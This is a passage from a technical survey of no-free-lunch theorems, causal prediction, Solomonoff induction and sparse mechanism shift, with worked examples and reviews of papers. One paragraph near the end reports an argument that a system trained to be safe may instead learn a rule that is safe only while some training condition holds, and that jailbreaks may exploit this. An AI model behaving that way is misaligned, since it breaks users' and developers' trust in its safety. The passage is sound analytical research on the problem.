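s · (4 + |b|)²

to the squared error. With s = 4, this is 64 for b = 0 and 100 for b = 1. Kostin and colleagues prove that for large enough shifts in new directions, the best predictor gives the affected features no weight. For smaller shifts, it keeps some weight on them because they help under ordinary conditions. In either case the lowest worst-case risk that anyone can guarantee depends on the assumed limit on the unknown effect. Without a limit, the worst case is infinite.

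They tested this on the activity of 28 genes, predicting each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data came from ordinary cells and from cells in which one of the three predictor genes was disabled. When the test cells had the same gene disabled, anchor regression and a related method did best. When some test cells had a different gene disabled, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the new predictor did best. Its lead grew as the share of those cells increased.

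### From good decisions to a causal model

The results so far start from limited causal knowledge and derive limits on prediction. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) goes in the opposite direction, proving that if an agent makes good decisions under enough different shifts, an approximate causal model of its environment can be recovered from its choices.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its mind. In the invented country where one town in ten is high, frost occurs on 60% of winter days in high towns, 10% in low ones and 15% overall. An agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a town has frost, without seeing its altitude, so its best guess is "no frost". Now let a machine create frost on a random fraction q of days. The best guess changes to "frost" when

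q + (1 − q) · 0.15 = 0.5,

which happens at q = 41%. An observer who sees the agent switch at that point can solve the equation for the 15%.

The observer can then ask what the agent would guess if all the towns moved downhill. The agent would switch from "no frost" to "frost" once a machine caused frost on 44% of days, which implies a natural frost rate of 10%. If all the towns moved uphill, it would guess "frost" from the start. It would switch to "no frost" once a machine prevented frost on 17% of days, which implies a natural rate of 60%. From these answers, the observer can tell that altitude affects frost, and by how much. If frost affected altitude instead, moving the towns would leave the switching point at 41%.

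The general theorem needs several premises.

- The agent's decision affects its reward but not the rest of the environment.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, which means that some variable the agent cannot see matters to the reward.
- Each variable has finitely many values, and the description of the environment includes all common causes.
- The agent does well under every random mixture of interventions that change a variable's value by a fixed rule, including interventions on hidden variables.

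If the agent's decisions are optimal, they determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the reward, except in cases that have probability zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. If the agent falls short of the best expected reward by up to δ, its decisions determine the probabilities approximately, with an error proportional to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may then go undetected. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions for all of these shifts.

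Richens and Everitt conclude that such an agent must have learned a causal model. Their proof shows that an observer could reconstruct one from the agent's decisions. It does not show how the agent stores the information, or whether anything inside it resembles a graph. The result also assumes that the agent adapts its decisions to each shift, for instance because somebody tells it what has changed. A fixed classifier that has to work in an unknown environment cannot adapt in this way.

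The theorem does limit learning from data. An algorithm that turned training data into good decisions under all these shifts would also reveal the causal model, so it can exist only if the data identify that model. As with altitude and temperature, the joint distribution of a feature and a label generally does not show which causes the other, so without further assumptions no algorithm can guarantee good decisions under every change to both. Unlabelled examples from the new environment can help because, if the label causes the features, a change in the label's distribution also changes the distribution of the features.

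The theorem requires success under every mixture, a very strong demand that Richens and Everitt call their most significant limitation. They expect an observer to recover a less complete model from an agent that copes with fewer shifts. The theorem is therefore consistent with predictors doing well on real benchmarks without any causal selection of features, as in Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks. Richens and Everitt also expect the theorem to extend to agents whose actions change the environment, since excluding such agents mainly simplifies the proofs.

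### Fokoué's necessity theorem

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, presents a "Statistical Necessity Theorem" as a causal analogue of Wolpert and Macready's theorem. Fokoué distinguishes causal features, whose relation to the label never changes, from spurious ones, whose relation to it differs between environments. According to the theorem, any predictor that uses spurious features has a higher worst-case risk than the best predictor based on causal features, which achieves the same lowest risk in every environment. It also states that ordinary training in one environment relies on any spurious features available and therefore fails in others.

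The proof of the first claim assumes that a feature must be a cause of the label if its relation to the label stays the same across environments. But an effect of the label also keeps the same relation to it when environments differ only in unrelated features, like the undisturbed effects in Kühne and colleagues' stable blanket.

A changing relation also does not always make a feature harmful. In the earlier model with one cause and one effect, the effect is spurious by Fokoué's definition if its strength g varies between 0.5 and 2, yet using it lowers the worst-case risk. The first claim is therefore false unless the environments vary enough, and the theorem does not include this condition.

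The second claim fails if there are hidden causes. Its proof assumes that the average label observed at given values of the causes equals the average label after an intervention that sets those values. In the ice-cream example, higher prices reduce sales, but hidden demand makes average sales the same at every price in the training data. A predictor based on that average will be wrong when a regulator changes the price.

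Fokoué also offers a supporting simulation, but the feature it labels "causal" is a noisy measurement of a cause of Y and does not itself affect Y. The predictor that stays accurate in the new environment also receives a direct cause of Y that the ordinary predictor does not, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of causal reasoning. Once its premises are repaired, Fokoué's result reduces to something close to the guarantee for causal prediction that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues had already proved.

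Fokoué's theorem also differs in form from the no-free-lunch theorem it is meant to resemble. It ranks predictors instead of showing that they tie, and it contains no average over environments. Because it assumes a structural causal model, it cannot show that guarantees are impossible without one.

The sounder causal results do not average over worlds either. Christiansen and colleagues' result for continuous functions and Kaur and colleagues' result for fixed constraints both have the form of the textbook no-free-lunch theorem, in which every learner has a bad case. Neither result depends on how likely the bad cases are, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald's objection to the uniform average does not apply to them. The causal hierarchy theorem does refer to almost every model, but it does not depend on a particular weighting of the models, because the exceptions have probability zero under any smooth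 weighting.

They also differ from Wolpert's theorem in that the right new data can settle the question, as with the sine and the polynomial. In the hospital example, one large randomised trial would be enough.

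## Simplicity as a general-purpose assumption

Causal guarantees require knowledge about each application, such as which mechanisms will stay the same in the next environment. Some researchers argue that it is enough, in every application, to assume that the data have a short description. A learner that prefers short descriptions would then need no other bias. This is a version of Occam's razor, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently made precise in the 1960s.

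### Short programs and Solomonoff's prior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed general-purpose computer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, compare a string of a million 1s, which has a short description, with the results of a million coin tosses, which would probably need a description about a million bits long. Most strings also lack a short description, because there are few short programs. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 1,024 has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string.

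Solomonoff used programs to assign probabilities. If somebody writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program p with ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2 to the power −ℓ(p). Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the chance that the output of such a random program begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x, leaving out any that consist of another such program with extra bits at the end. Solomonoff induction predicts that the bit after x is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x).

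Suppose the string so far is 0101010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 20 bits long and switches to printing only 1s after the tenth symbol. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻²⁰, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 1024/1025, or 99.9%. The longer program keeps the remaining 1/1025, and it would be the only program that still fits if the next symbol were 1.

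### Free lunches for simple problems

Lattimore and Hutter replaced Wolpert's uniform average over target functions with Solomonoff's prior and proved that some algorithms then do better than guessing on unseen inputs. Their algorithm answers 1 for every unseen input if all the training labels are 1. Otherwise it gives whichever constant answer has the lower expected error, which is never worse than guessing.

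The advantage comes from the function that is 1 everywhere. Its program stays short however many inputs there are, so its probability never falls below some fixed level. The program for any other function that fits an all-1 training set must specify where the exceptions are, and the function becomes less probable as the number of inputs grows. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because the algorithm may gain from only one function.

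They also proved a more useful result about an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with the training data. Suppose there are n inputs, and somebody tosses a biased coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set, so that a small fraction θ of them do. If the target has complexity K, the algorithm's error on the other inputs is at most roughly

2K / (θn).

With a million inputs, a tenth of them labelled, and a target that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this is about 2%, ignoring some smaller terms.

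The proof treats the record of which inputs a coin selected for training as a string to compress. If the chosen rule disagrees with the target on an input, that input cannot have been in the training set, so anyone who knew both rules could fill in part of the record. Describing the two rules takes at most 2K bits, because the chosen rule is no more complex than the target. But a record of coin tosses has no shorter description, so the disagreements cannot save more bits than it takes to describe the rules, which limits how many disagreements there can be.

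### Are real data simple?

Assuming that problems are simple helps a learner only if real problems are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by using neural networks to compress labels. If a classifier assigns probability p to the correct label, a suitable code can record that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. For example, recording one of ten labels for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits without a classifier. A classifier that assigns every correct label a probability of 0.8 reduces this to about 16,000. The labels are therefore compressible if the classifier takes up less than 150,000 bits.

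Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of most of the tabular data sets they tried, and of two standard image data sets, to less than their original size, even counting the network and the decompression program. They also proved that if labels are random, no classifier much smaller than the data set can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the training examples. Almost all the data sets in Wolpert's uniform average have random labels like these.

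A short description also limits the difference between training error and risk. For n independent examples from one distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk of h ≤ training error of h + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the number of bits in the shortest self-contained program for h. A rule of 10,000 bits with a million training examples has a risk at most about 6 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence.

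Goldblum and colleagues tested how general a network's bias is by giving tables of data to networks designed for photographs. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature, so neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The networks still predicted outcomes such as airline delays well, and bounds of this type came close to the networks' actual test errors.

The researchers also measured the probability that the language model GPT-3 assigned to number sequences. They generated the sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The average probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produces the sequence, and the largest version of GPT-3 assigned simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

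GPT-3 might have learned its preference for simplicity from human text. Goldblum and colleagues therefore generated ten-bit sequences from GPT-2 models with random weights, which had seen no data. Sequences that repeated a short block were exponentially more common than those that did not, and training strengthened the preference. This is good evidence that the network's design contributes a bias, although repetition is only one kind of simplicity.

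### Soft preferences in flexible models

A preference for simple rules does not have to exclude complicated ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends models that can represent almost anything but have what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias towards simple solutions. One example is a polynomial with many terms, where the learner minimises its error on the data plus a penalty

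Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

Here wⱼ is the weight on the jth power of x, so the polynomial can still use high powers, but they are penalised more heavily. On three problems of different complexity, a polynomial of degree 15 with such a penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, for every amount of training data.

Wilson uses the same idea to explain why a neural network that can fit random labels may still predict well after training on real ones. A flexible polynomial with a soft bias can also fit pure noise, but its fit is smoother when the data allow it. The bound above depends on the description length of the learned rule, not on how many other rules the learner could have chosen. One bound of this type guaranteed, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on a standard image dataset for a network with millions of parameters.

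However, the bound does not justify preferring simple rules. As Wilson notes, it holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data, including one that favours complicated rules. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar point about VC dimension, which does not change when every rule in a class is combined with the same fixed function by "exclusive or" (XOR). A class built around "cat XOR pixel colour" therefore has the same guarantee as one built around "cat".

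### Two small classes that fit the same data

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The known values are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the task is to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them. The table compares two of these functions, using arithmetic in which numbers start again at 0 after 18.

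| Function | f(4), f(8), f(11) | f(0) | A class that contains it | Size of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4, 8, 11 | 0 | ax + b | 361 |
| x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) | 4, 8, 11 | 9 | x³ − 4x² + ax + b | 361 |

Most people would guess that f(0) is 0. The class in the lower row looks contrived because somebody built it from the three observations. But if somebody had chosen it before seeing them, it would have the same guarantee against overfitting under learning theory as the class of straight lines. Each class fits badly if the true function is the other one in the table.

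Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the ultimate justification for preferring straight lines cannot be that they have often worked before. Suppose a learner faces a series of N prediction problems and finds out the entire target function of each one after attempting it. If we number all the possible target functions, the series is itself a function, from each problem's position to the number of its target. As in Wolpert's theorem, whatever the first m targets were, every possible target comes next in equally many of the series that begin with those m targets.

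Evolution faces this problem too. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the 19 numbers to themselves. Every day brings one number x, and only creatures whose function returns x survive. After days with 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors handle those numbers correctly. But if every function was equally common at first, only one in 19 of them will survive a new number on the fourth day. Selection improves the survival rate on new numbers only if suitable functions were already more common in the original population. Ebtekar and colleagues think they would be in a real population, because molecules form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones.

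This is also their reply to Goldblum and colleagues. They accept that real data sets and neural networks both tend toward low complexity, but the evidence for this comes from past data sets. Using that evidence to predict that the next data set will be simple requires the same kind of inference that the evidence was supposed to justify.

### Accessibility from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore ask which predictors a person or machine could actually use. A predictor with next year's sports results written into its code would do very well, but nobody can write it today. They call information accessible if a short string can retrieve it. A one-line command retrieves the text of *Hamlet* for someone with an internet connection, and the title is enough for someone who has memorised the play.

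Whether a string counts as simple depends on the information a learner already has, which Ebtekar and colleagues call its information vantage point. They represent it by a general-purpose computer with access to a store of data q, such as a snapshot of the web with all its software. Their version of Solomonoff's prior is the probability that a random program with access to q produces the observed data. A complicated program therefore counts as simple if a short instruction is enough to retrieve it from q.

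Under log loss, a predictor that gave probability p to the bit that occurred loses log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 for a probability of one half and 0 for certainty. A mixture of predictors never loses much more than its best member. If one member has weight w, the mixture always gives the data at least w times the probability that this member gives them, so its total loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than that member's. For a member with weight 2⁻²⁰, the difference is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is.

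The main theorem improves on this. For every sequence of data x and every rival predictor,

loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ I + a constant.

The quantity I is the information about x that the rival's program adds to q. It is the number of bits needed to describe x given q, minus the number needed given both q and the rival's program. The constant depends only on the reference computer, and a suitable choice of computer makes it small.

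Suppose x records 1,000 coin tosses. A rival with the results in its code has no loss, while the universal predictor loses about 1,000 bits. This difference is consistent with the theorem because the rival's code contains 1,000 bits of information about x that are not in q. If x is a long run of 1s and the rival always predicts 1, its code adds almost no information, so the universal predictor's total loss is at most slightly higher than the rival's.

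The proof first gives the universal predictor access to the rival's program. A short random program might then run the rival's program, so the universal predictor assigns x at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival assigns it. Without access, the universal predictor may assign x a lower probability. The information I is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for x with access to its probability without access.

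A further theorem limits how anyone could find a better rival. If a design process uses q, some random bits, and r bits of new code, the program it produces contains on average at most about r bits of additional information about x. An engineer who knows only what is in q therefore can't reliably write a short program that designs a much better predictor.

These theorems do not require the world to be simple. Like Schurz's guarantee for meta-induction, which inspired the approach, they hold for each sequence separately and show only that no accessible alternative is much better than the universal predictor. If x is random from the learner's perspective, neither the universal predictor nor any alternative the learner could use will do better than guessing.

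### How close neural networks come

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that modern AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, citing several kinds of evidence. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that functions a narrow network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weights, so even random weights that happen to fit the training data tend to produce such a function. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network to approximate Solomonoff induction on the output of random programs. Wan and Mei (2025) make a similar case for language models in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*.

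This is evidence for a bias towards some kinds of simplicity, but not yet for a bias towards all short programs. As Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge, a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program, and nobody knows how far the result extends or what it implies for practical training. Goldblum and colleagues add that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can do only limited computation per input, which prevents them from carrying out many short algorithms. Studies have found that they fail on some simple recursive problems.

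Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch theorems also apply to the training data in the experiment with random programs, so the data alone cannot explain the network's success on new sequences. Some of the necessary bias must come from the network or the training method. Measuring that bias before training, as Goldblum and colleagues did with GPT-2, is a more direct test.

### Three objections

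Description length depends on the language. If two general-purpose languages can run each other's programs through an interpreter, their measures of complexity differ by at most the length of the interpreter, which can be arbitrarily large. For sequences of any fixed length, one can choose a language that gives Solomonoff's prior almost any shape. The usual reply is that data eventually outweigh a bad choice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language.

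That reply fails when two rules agree on all the training data. If the program for "cat" is 30 bits shorter than the one for "cat XOR pixel colour", the prior favours "cat" by about a billion to one. In a language where the XOR program is 30 bits shorter, the prior favours the XOR rule by the same factor. More red-pixel photographs don't change the odds, because both rules predict every label correctly.

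Ebtekar and colleagues avoid choosing a language arbitrarily by storing in q every language that people already use. This explains which descriptions are short for a particular learner. But it doesn't guarantee that the learner's existing concepts will suit new conditions, just as the long use of "green" gave Goodman no independent reason to expect it to work better than "grue".

Wolpert objects that researchers such as Lattimore and Hutter merely assume a particular prior and then find that some algorithms suit it, which is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. Lattimore and Hutter agree that they assume a bias, but call it universal because it favours no particular kind of structure. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Rathmanner and Hutter argue that treating all observations as equally possible is absurd in any real situation. The uniform average is a poor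 description of the world, but this does not establish that Solomonoff's prior is a good one. Wolpert's objection has less force against the regret theorem because the theorem assumes no distribution over worlds, but for the same reason the theorem cannot guarantee accurate predictions.

The remaining objection is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no program can determine in general which other programs will ever finish. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method could replace it without some loss. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one to which the predictor assigns a higher probability. The predictor is wrong every time, yet a simple modification of its program predicts the sequence perfectly. Tom Sterkenburg stated the general conclusion in the title of a 2019 article, *Putnam's diagonal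 argument and the impossibility of a universal learning machine*. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg is among the critics of treating the method as a gold standard.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an ideal against which practical methods can be compared, and that approximations can approach it. One approximation runs all programs in parallel and gives less time to longer ones. It competes with every short and fast predictor, but the extra time it needs grows exponentially with the predictor's length. The running time is multiplied by about a million for a 20-bit program and by about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program.

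Putnam's construction also applies to the ideal universal predictor. When it must answer 0 or 1 and the loss counts mistakes, some sequence makes it wrong every time, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time on that sequence. The regret theorem therefore applies to log loss, where a predictor can express uncertainty, but not to the zero-one loss in Wolpert's theorem. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because constructing it requires the universal predictor, which is incomputable.

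### When the test conditions differ

The bounds on risk assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and Goldblum and colleagues treat out-of-distribution failures as a separate subject. Lattimore and Hutter give an example where a preference for simplicity causes such a failure even though the target is very simple. The inputs are the 16 strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. If the training set contains only the eight strings that begin with 0, every training label is 0. The simplest rule that fits them is then probably "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. With randomly chosen training strings, the simplest rule would very likely have been the correct one.

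A soft preference can also have different effects inside and outside the training range. Suppose a learner fits a curve through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), using x and x² with Wilson's penalty and γ = 10. The penalty is lowest with weights of 10/11 on x and 1/11 on x². At x = ½ the curve is at 0.48, close to the straight line's 0.5, but at x = 10 it is at 18.2, while the line is at 10. The x² term has little effect between the training points but accounts for half of the prediction at x = 10.

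Simplicity favours "cat" over "cat XOR pixel colour" in any ordinary language. But a spurious feature can also be simpler than the intended one, as recognising grass takes less code than recognising the shape of a cow. Suppose a rule that tells cows from camels by the background takes 100 bits and is wrong about 5% of the training photographs, while a rule based on shape takes 10,000 bits and makes no mistakes. The table shows how many bits it takes in total to describe the labels with each rule, including about 0.29 bits per photograph to record the background rule's exceptions.

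| Training photographs | Background rule with exceptions | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 390 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 28,700 bits | 10,000 bits |

The shape rule becomes the shorter description at about 35,000 photographs. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the background rule would have no exceptions and would stay shorter for any number of photographs. More data also do not remove the problem in Colored MNIST. Colour is the simpler feature there, and it also predicts the training labels better, agreeing with them in 85% of the pooled images compared with 75% for the digit.

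Neural networks rely on such features. Ebtekar and colleagues mention an image classifier that tells water birds from land birds by the water in the background. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites earlier work on this tendency under the names "gradient starvation" and "shortcut learning". Gradient starvation follows from the usual training loss, under which a training example changes the network's output in proportion to 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If an easy feature has already raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the example's influence is fifty times weaker, so it does little to make the network learn a harder feature.

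Ebtekar and colleagues suggest asking whether the universal predictor would make the same mistake as a learner. If it would not, a better general-purpose algorithm might solve the problem. If it would, the learner lacks information that people have, such as that a bird keeps its species when it flies inland, and somebody has to supply that information through new data or an explicit assumption. The distinction is useful, although nobody can compute the universal predictor's answer exactly.

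Solomonoff induction's guarantee also covers only total loss. Lattimore and Hutter point out that it can bound the number of mistakes on a predictable sequence without indicating where they will occur. Like the guarantee for meta-induction, it is therefore little help to a classifier that gets no labels after training and may make most of its mistakes in the new environment.

Predictions also depend on how the learner treats its earlier data. After a long run of 0s, a universal predictor that treats the next bit as part of the same sequence becomes almost certain of another 0. If it starts afresh and treats the old sequence as background information in q, it keeps a substantial probability on 1. Ebtekar and colleagues show that starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new episode, but a weaker guarantee for the total across episodes. The user still has to decide where one episode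 ends and another begins.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI safety. Suppose developers train a system to give safe responses, and some condition E holds throughout training but not after release. The rules "safe" and "safe while E holds, dangerous otherwise" fit the training data equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that many jailbreaks, which make language models ignore their safety training, work by creating a situation where such a condition no longer holds. A preference for simplicity favours "safe" only if the exception takes extra code from the system's vantage point.

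Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity can also fail to identify what somebody wants. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's errors. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Someone who always buys bread may want bread and choose well, or may want to avoid it and choose as badly as possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description barely longer, so simplicity barely distinguishes these explanations. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that the person wants nothing and buys bread regardless. The argument assumes that explanations are written in a reasonable programming language,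 since an artificial one could make any explanation short. It also assumes that the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so further observation would not help. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, which behaviour alone cannot provide.

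## Sparsity as an assumption

A preference for short descriptions applies to data of every kind, so it gives little guidance about which parts of a system will change in a new environment. Sparsity is a more specific assumption, but researchers use the word for two claims. One is sparse mechanism shift, the claim that a change of environment alters only a few mechanisms. The other is that the target function is a sparse hypothesis, meaning that it depends on only a few of the available features.

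The assumption that a label depends on few features does not imply that few mechanisms change, nor does the second assumption imply the first. A label may depend on a thousand features when only one mechanism changes, and a label that depends on two features may continue to do so while the mechanisms of all the other variables change.

### Few changes in the causal order

In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues stated the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually leave some of the causal mechanisms unchanged. They present this as a consequence of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which a change in one mechanism is no reason to expect changes in the others. The words "small" and "usually" are imprecise, so later researchers had to decide how to quantify the claim.

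The joint distribution of altitude and frost factorises in the causal order, as p(altitude) p(frost | altitude), or in the non-causal order, as p(frost) p(altitude | frost). The table gives both factorisations for the invented countries with frosty winter days.

| Part of the distribution | First country | Country with more high towns | Colder country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: share of high towns | 10% | 50% | 10% |
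| Causal: frost in low towns, in high towns | 10%, 60% | 10%, 60% | 30%, 80% |
| Non-causal: frost overall | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| Non-causal: share of high towns on frosty days, on other days | 40%, 5% | 86%, 31% | 23%, 3% |

Each of the other countries differs from the first in one mechanism. This changes only one row in the causal order, but both rows in the non-causal order.

This is a reason for a learner to store mechanisms separately. Someone who moves to the country with more high towns, and knows that only the altitudes differ, must re-estimate one number instead of the three that the non-causal description would require.

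### The Mechanism Shift Score

Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf proved in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) that this pattern holds in general. If one variable causes another and either of the two mechanisms changes, both parts of the non-causal description change, barring exact coincidences. When only one mechanism has changed, researchers can therefore tell from the data which variable is the cause.

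For larger systems they propose the Mechanism Shift Score. For a candidate causal graph, take every pair of environments and every variable, and count how often

p(variable | its direct causes in that graph)

differs between the two environments. The graph with the lowest count is the best candidate.

Between the first country and each of the others, the graph "altitude causes frost" has one change and the reversed graph has two. Between the second and third countries, the correct graph has two changes and the reversed graph has only one, because both countries happen to have frost on 35% of days. The totals are 4 for the correct graph and 5 for the reversed one, so the score picks the correct graph. The faithfulness assumption excludes coincidences like the matching 35%. Without them, every change in a true mechanism also appears in any other graph, so no graph can score lower than the true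 one.

Other graphs may tie with it, however. The candidates are the graphs that imply the same pattern of independence among the variables, which data from a single environment cannot tell apart. Suppose there are G of them, and each mechanism independently has probability ρ of differing between any two environments. With an even number n of environments, the true graph is the only one with the lowest score with probability at least

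1 − G · (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(n/2).

If three variables are all directly connected, G is 6. A 95% guarantee then takes 34 environments for ρ = 0.5 and 102 for ρ = 0.1 or ρ = 0.9. The guarantee is strongest when half of the mechanisms change. In this theorem, "sparse" means only that some mechanisms change and others do not.

Comparing environments two at a time is essential because both the altitudes and the frost rates vary across the three countries together. A method that pools the data therefore finds changes in both and cannot orient the arrow. In simulations with six variables and an error-free test for changes, the score recovered the whole graph once there were enough environments, while the pooled method revealed no more than a single environment could.

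Perry and colleagues also applied the score to measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. Most of the arrows matched the accepted network, and the literature is ambiguous about the direction of those that did not. Perry and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects two measured variables within an environment. They call sparse mechanism shift a hypothesis because users cannot easily verify it.

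### Sparse shifts as a prior

*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (Garg, Stettler et al., 2026) builds the hypothesis into a Bayesian method for survey data. The method treats people's answers as signs of a few hidden variables, such as values or opinions, which affect each other through causal mechanisms. Each country or region is an environment. The prior gives every mechanism an expected 10% chance of changing in a given environment.

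This prior alone did not work well. It penalises changes for being numerous but not for being too small to detect, and the method explained random fluctuations as many weak interventions that had never happened. So Garg and colleagues added a minimum size for a change. For a yes-or-no variable that is normally "yes" half the time, their threshold excludes any shift that leaves the frequency of "yes" between about 29% and 71%. The method therefore assumes that large changes are rare and ignores smaller ones.

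Applied to the World Values Survey of 2017–2022, the method found hidden variables that resemble economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, with the first two affecting the third. These variables agree with a widely used map of cultural differences between countries. But nobody knows the true mechanisms behind the answers, and the researchers assumed sparsity from the start, so the result is not evidence that shifts between countries are sparse. In a more controlled test, which used a language model's survey answers under interventions the researchers chose, the method recovered partisanship and opinions on four issues.

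### When many mechanisms change

Garg and colleagues point out that shared mechanisms restrict nothing if all of them may change in every environment. An earlier theorem by Guo and colleagues shows that a learner with enough environments can still identify which of two variables is the cause when the cause's distribution and the mechanism both vary, provided they vary independently of each other. If the learner mistakes the effect for the cause, the two corresponding parts generally vary together. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that variation in only one of the two is also enough. Montagna and Locatello's theorem about three environments even requires every noise distribution to change. For finding causes, independent changes can therefore partly replace sparse ones.

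Prediction is harder if everything changes a little. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, give the example of research teams repeating the same study. Many small, unintended differences in procedure may affect every part of the data, so there may be no invariant predictor. Jeong and Rothenhäusler model such a shift by dividing the possible cases into many small groups and multiplying each group's probability by a separate random factor.

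In this model, two data sets that deviate from the target in similar ways do so for every measurable quantity. Data on gene activity in 44 human tissues gave this some support. The researchers calculated how strongly each of 1,000 random pairs of genes varied together in each tissue. The values in one tissue explained 71% of the variation in the other for one pair of related tissues, but only 2% for a pair of unrelated tissues.

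Their remedy is to weight whole data sets instead of single examples. Suppose two sources deviate from the target independently, and the second has four times the variance of the first. If using only the first gives one unit of excess error, equal weights give 1.25 units and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.8, so the worse source still helps a little when its weight is small. The method chooses weights that make the mixed sources' inputs match the target's on average.

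They tested this by predicting incomes in other US states from Californian data, then adding more and more data from Puerto Rico. For Texas, a little Puerto Rican data helped every method, but larger amounts increased the error of ordinary training and of the standard reweighting for covariate shift. For Washington, it increased the error of both of those methods from the start. The error of Jeong and Rothenhäusler's method stayed low for both states.

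This approach makes its own structural assumption, that a source with inputs similar to the target's also has similar labels. Two of the invented countries violate it, because they have frost equally often but differ in how frost relates to altitude.

Methods designed for a change in one mechanism can fail when even two change at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares two ways of estimating how a model will perform after a shift. Each was accurate only when the mechanism it was designed for had changed, and neither was accurate when both had changed.

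Changes may also look dense because a variable is missing. If customers' incomes affect sales of both wine and cheese, and a shop does not record incomes, a single change in incomes looks like two changed mechanisms. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that the true mechanisms change independently and that each differs between two environments less than half the time. Under these assumptions, apparent mechanisms that repeatedly change together suggest a hidden common cause or a bias in how the examples were selected.

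### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson and colleagues make no assumption about how many mechanisms change. They assume that the target function f depends on at most k of n features, and that the learner considers only rules with the same limit. Let h be the rule it returns, and let A be the set of features that f or h uses. Their main theorem says that, up to a constant factor,

(d + k log n)/ε · log(1/(δε))

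training examples are enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every allowed rule that fits all the training examples has risk at most ε in every test environment where the features in A have the same joint distribution as in training. Here d is the VC dimension of the rules that the learner may apply to any k chosen features. All the other features can change in any way and can take values that never occurred in training.

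The proof first uses ordinary learning theory to bound the training risk by ε for every rule that fits this many examples. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A, which have the same joint distribution in both environments. So h and f disagree equally often in both, and the test risk equals the training risk.

The environments must agree on more than the features that f uses. If h is the rule "cat XOR pixel colour", for example, it fails when only the pixel changes. The theorem excludes this case because A includes the pixel when h uses it. A learner limited to one feature cannot return this rule, and it would also reject "grue", which depends on the time as well as the stone.

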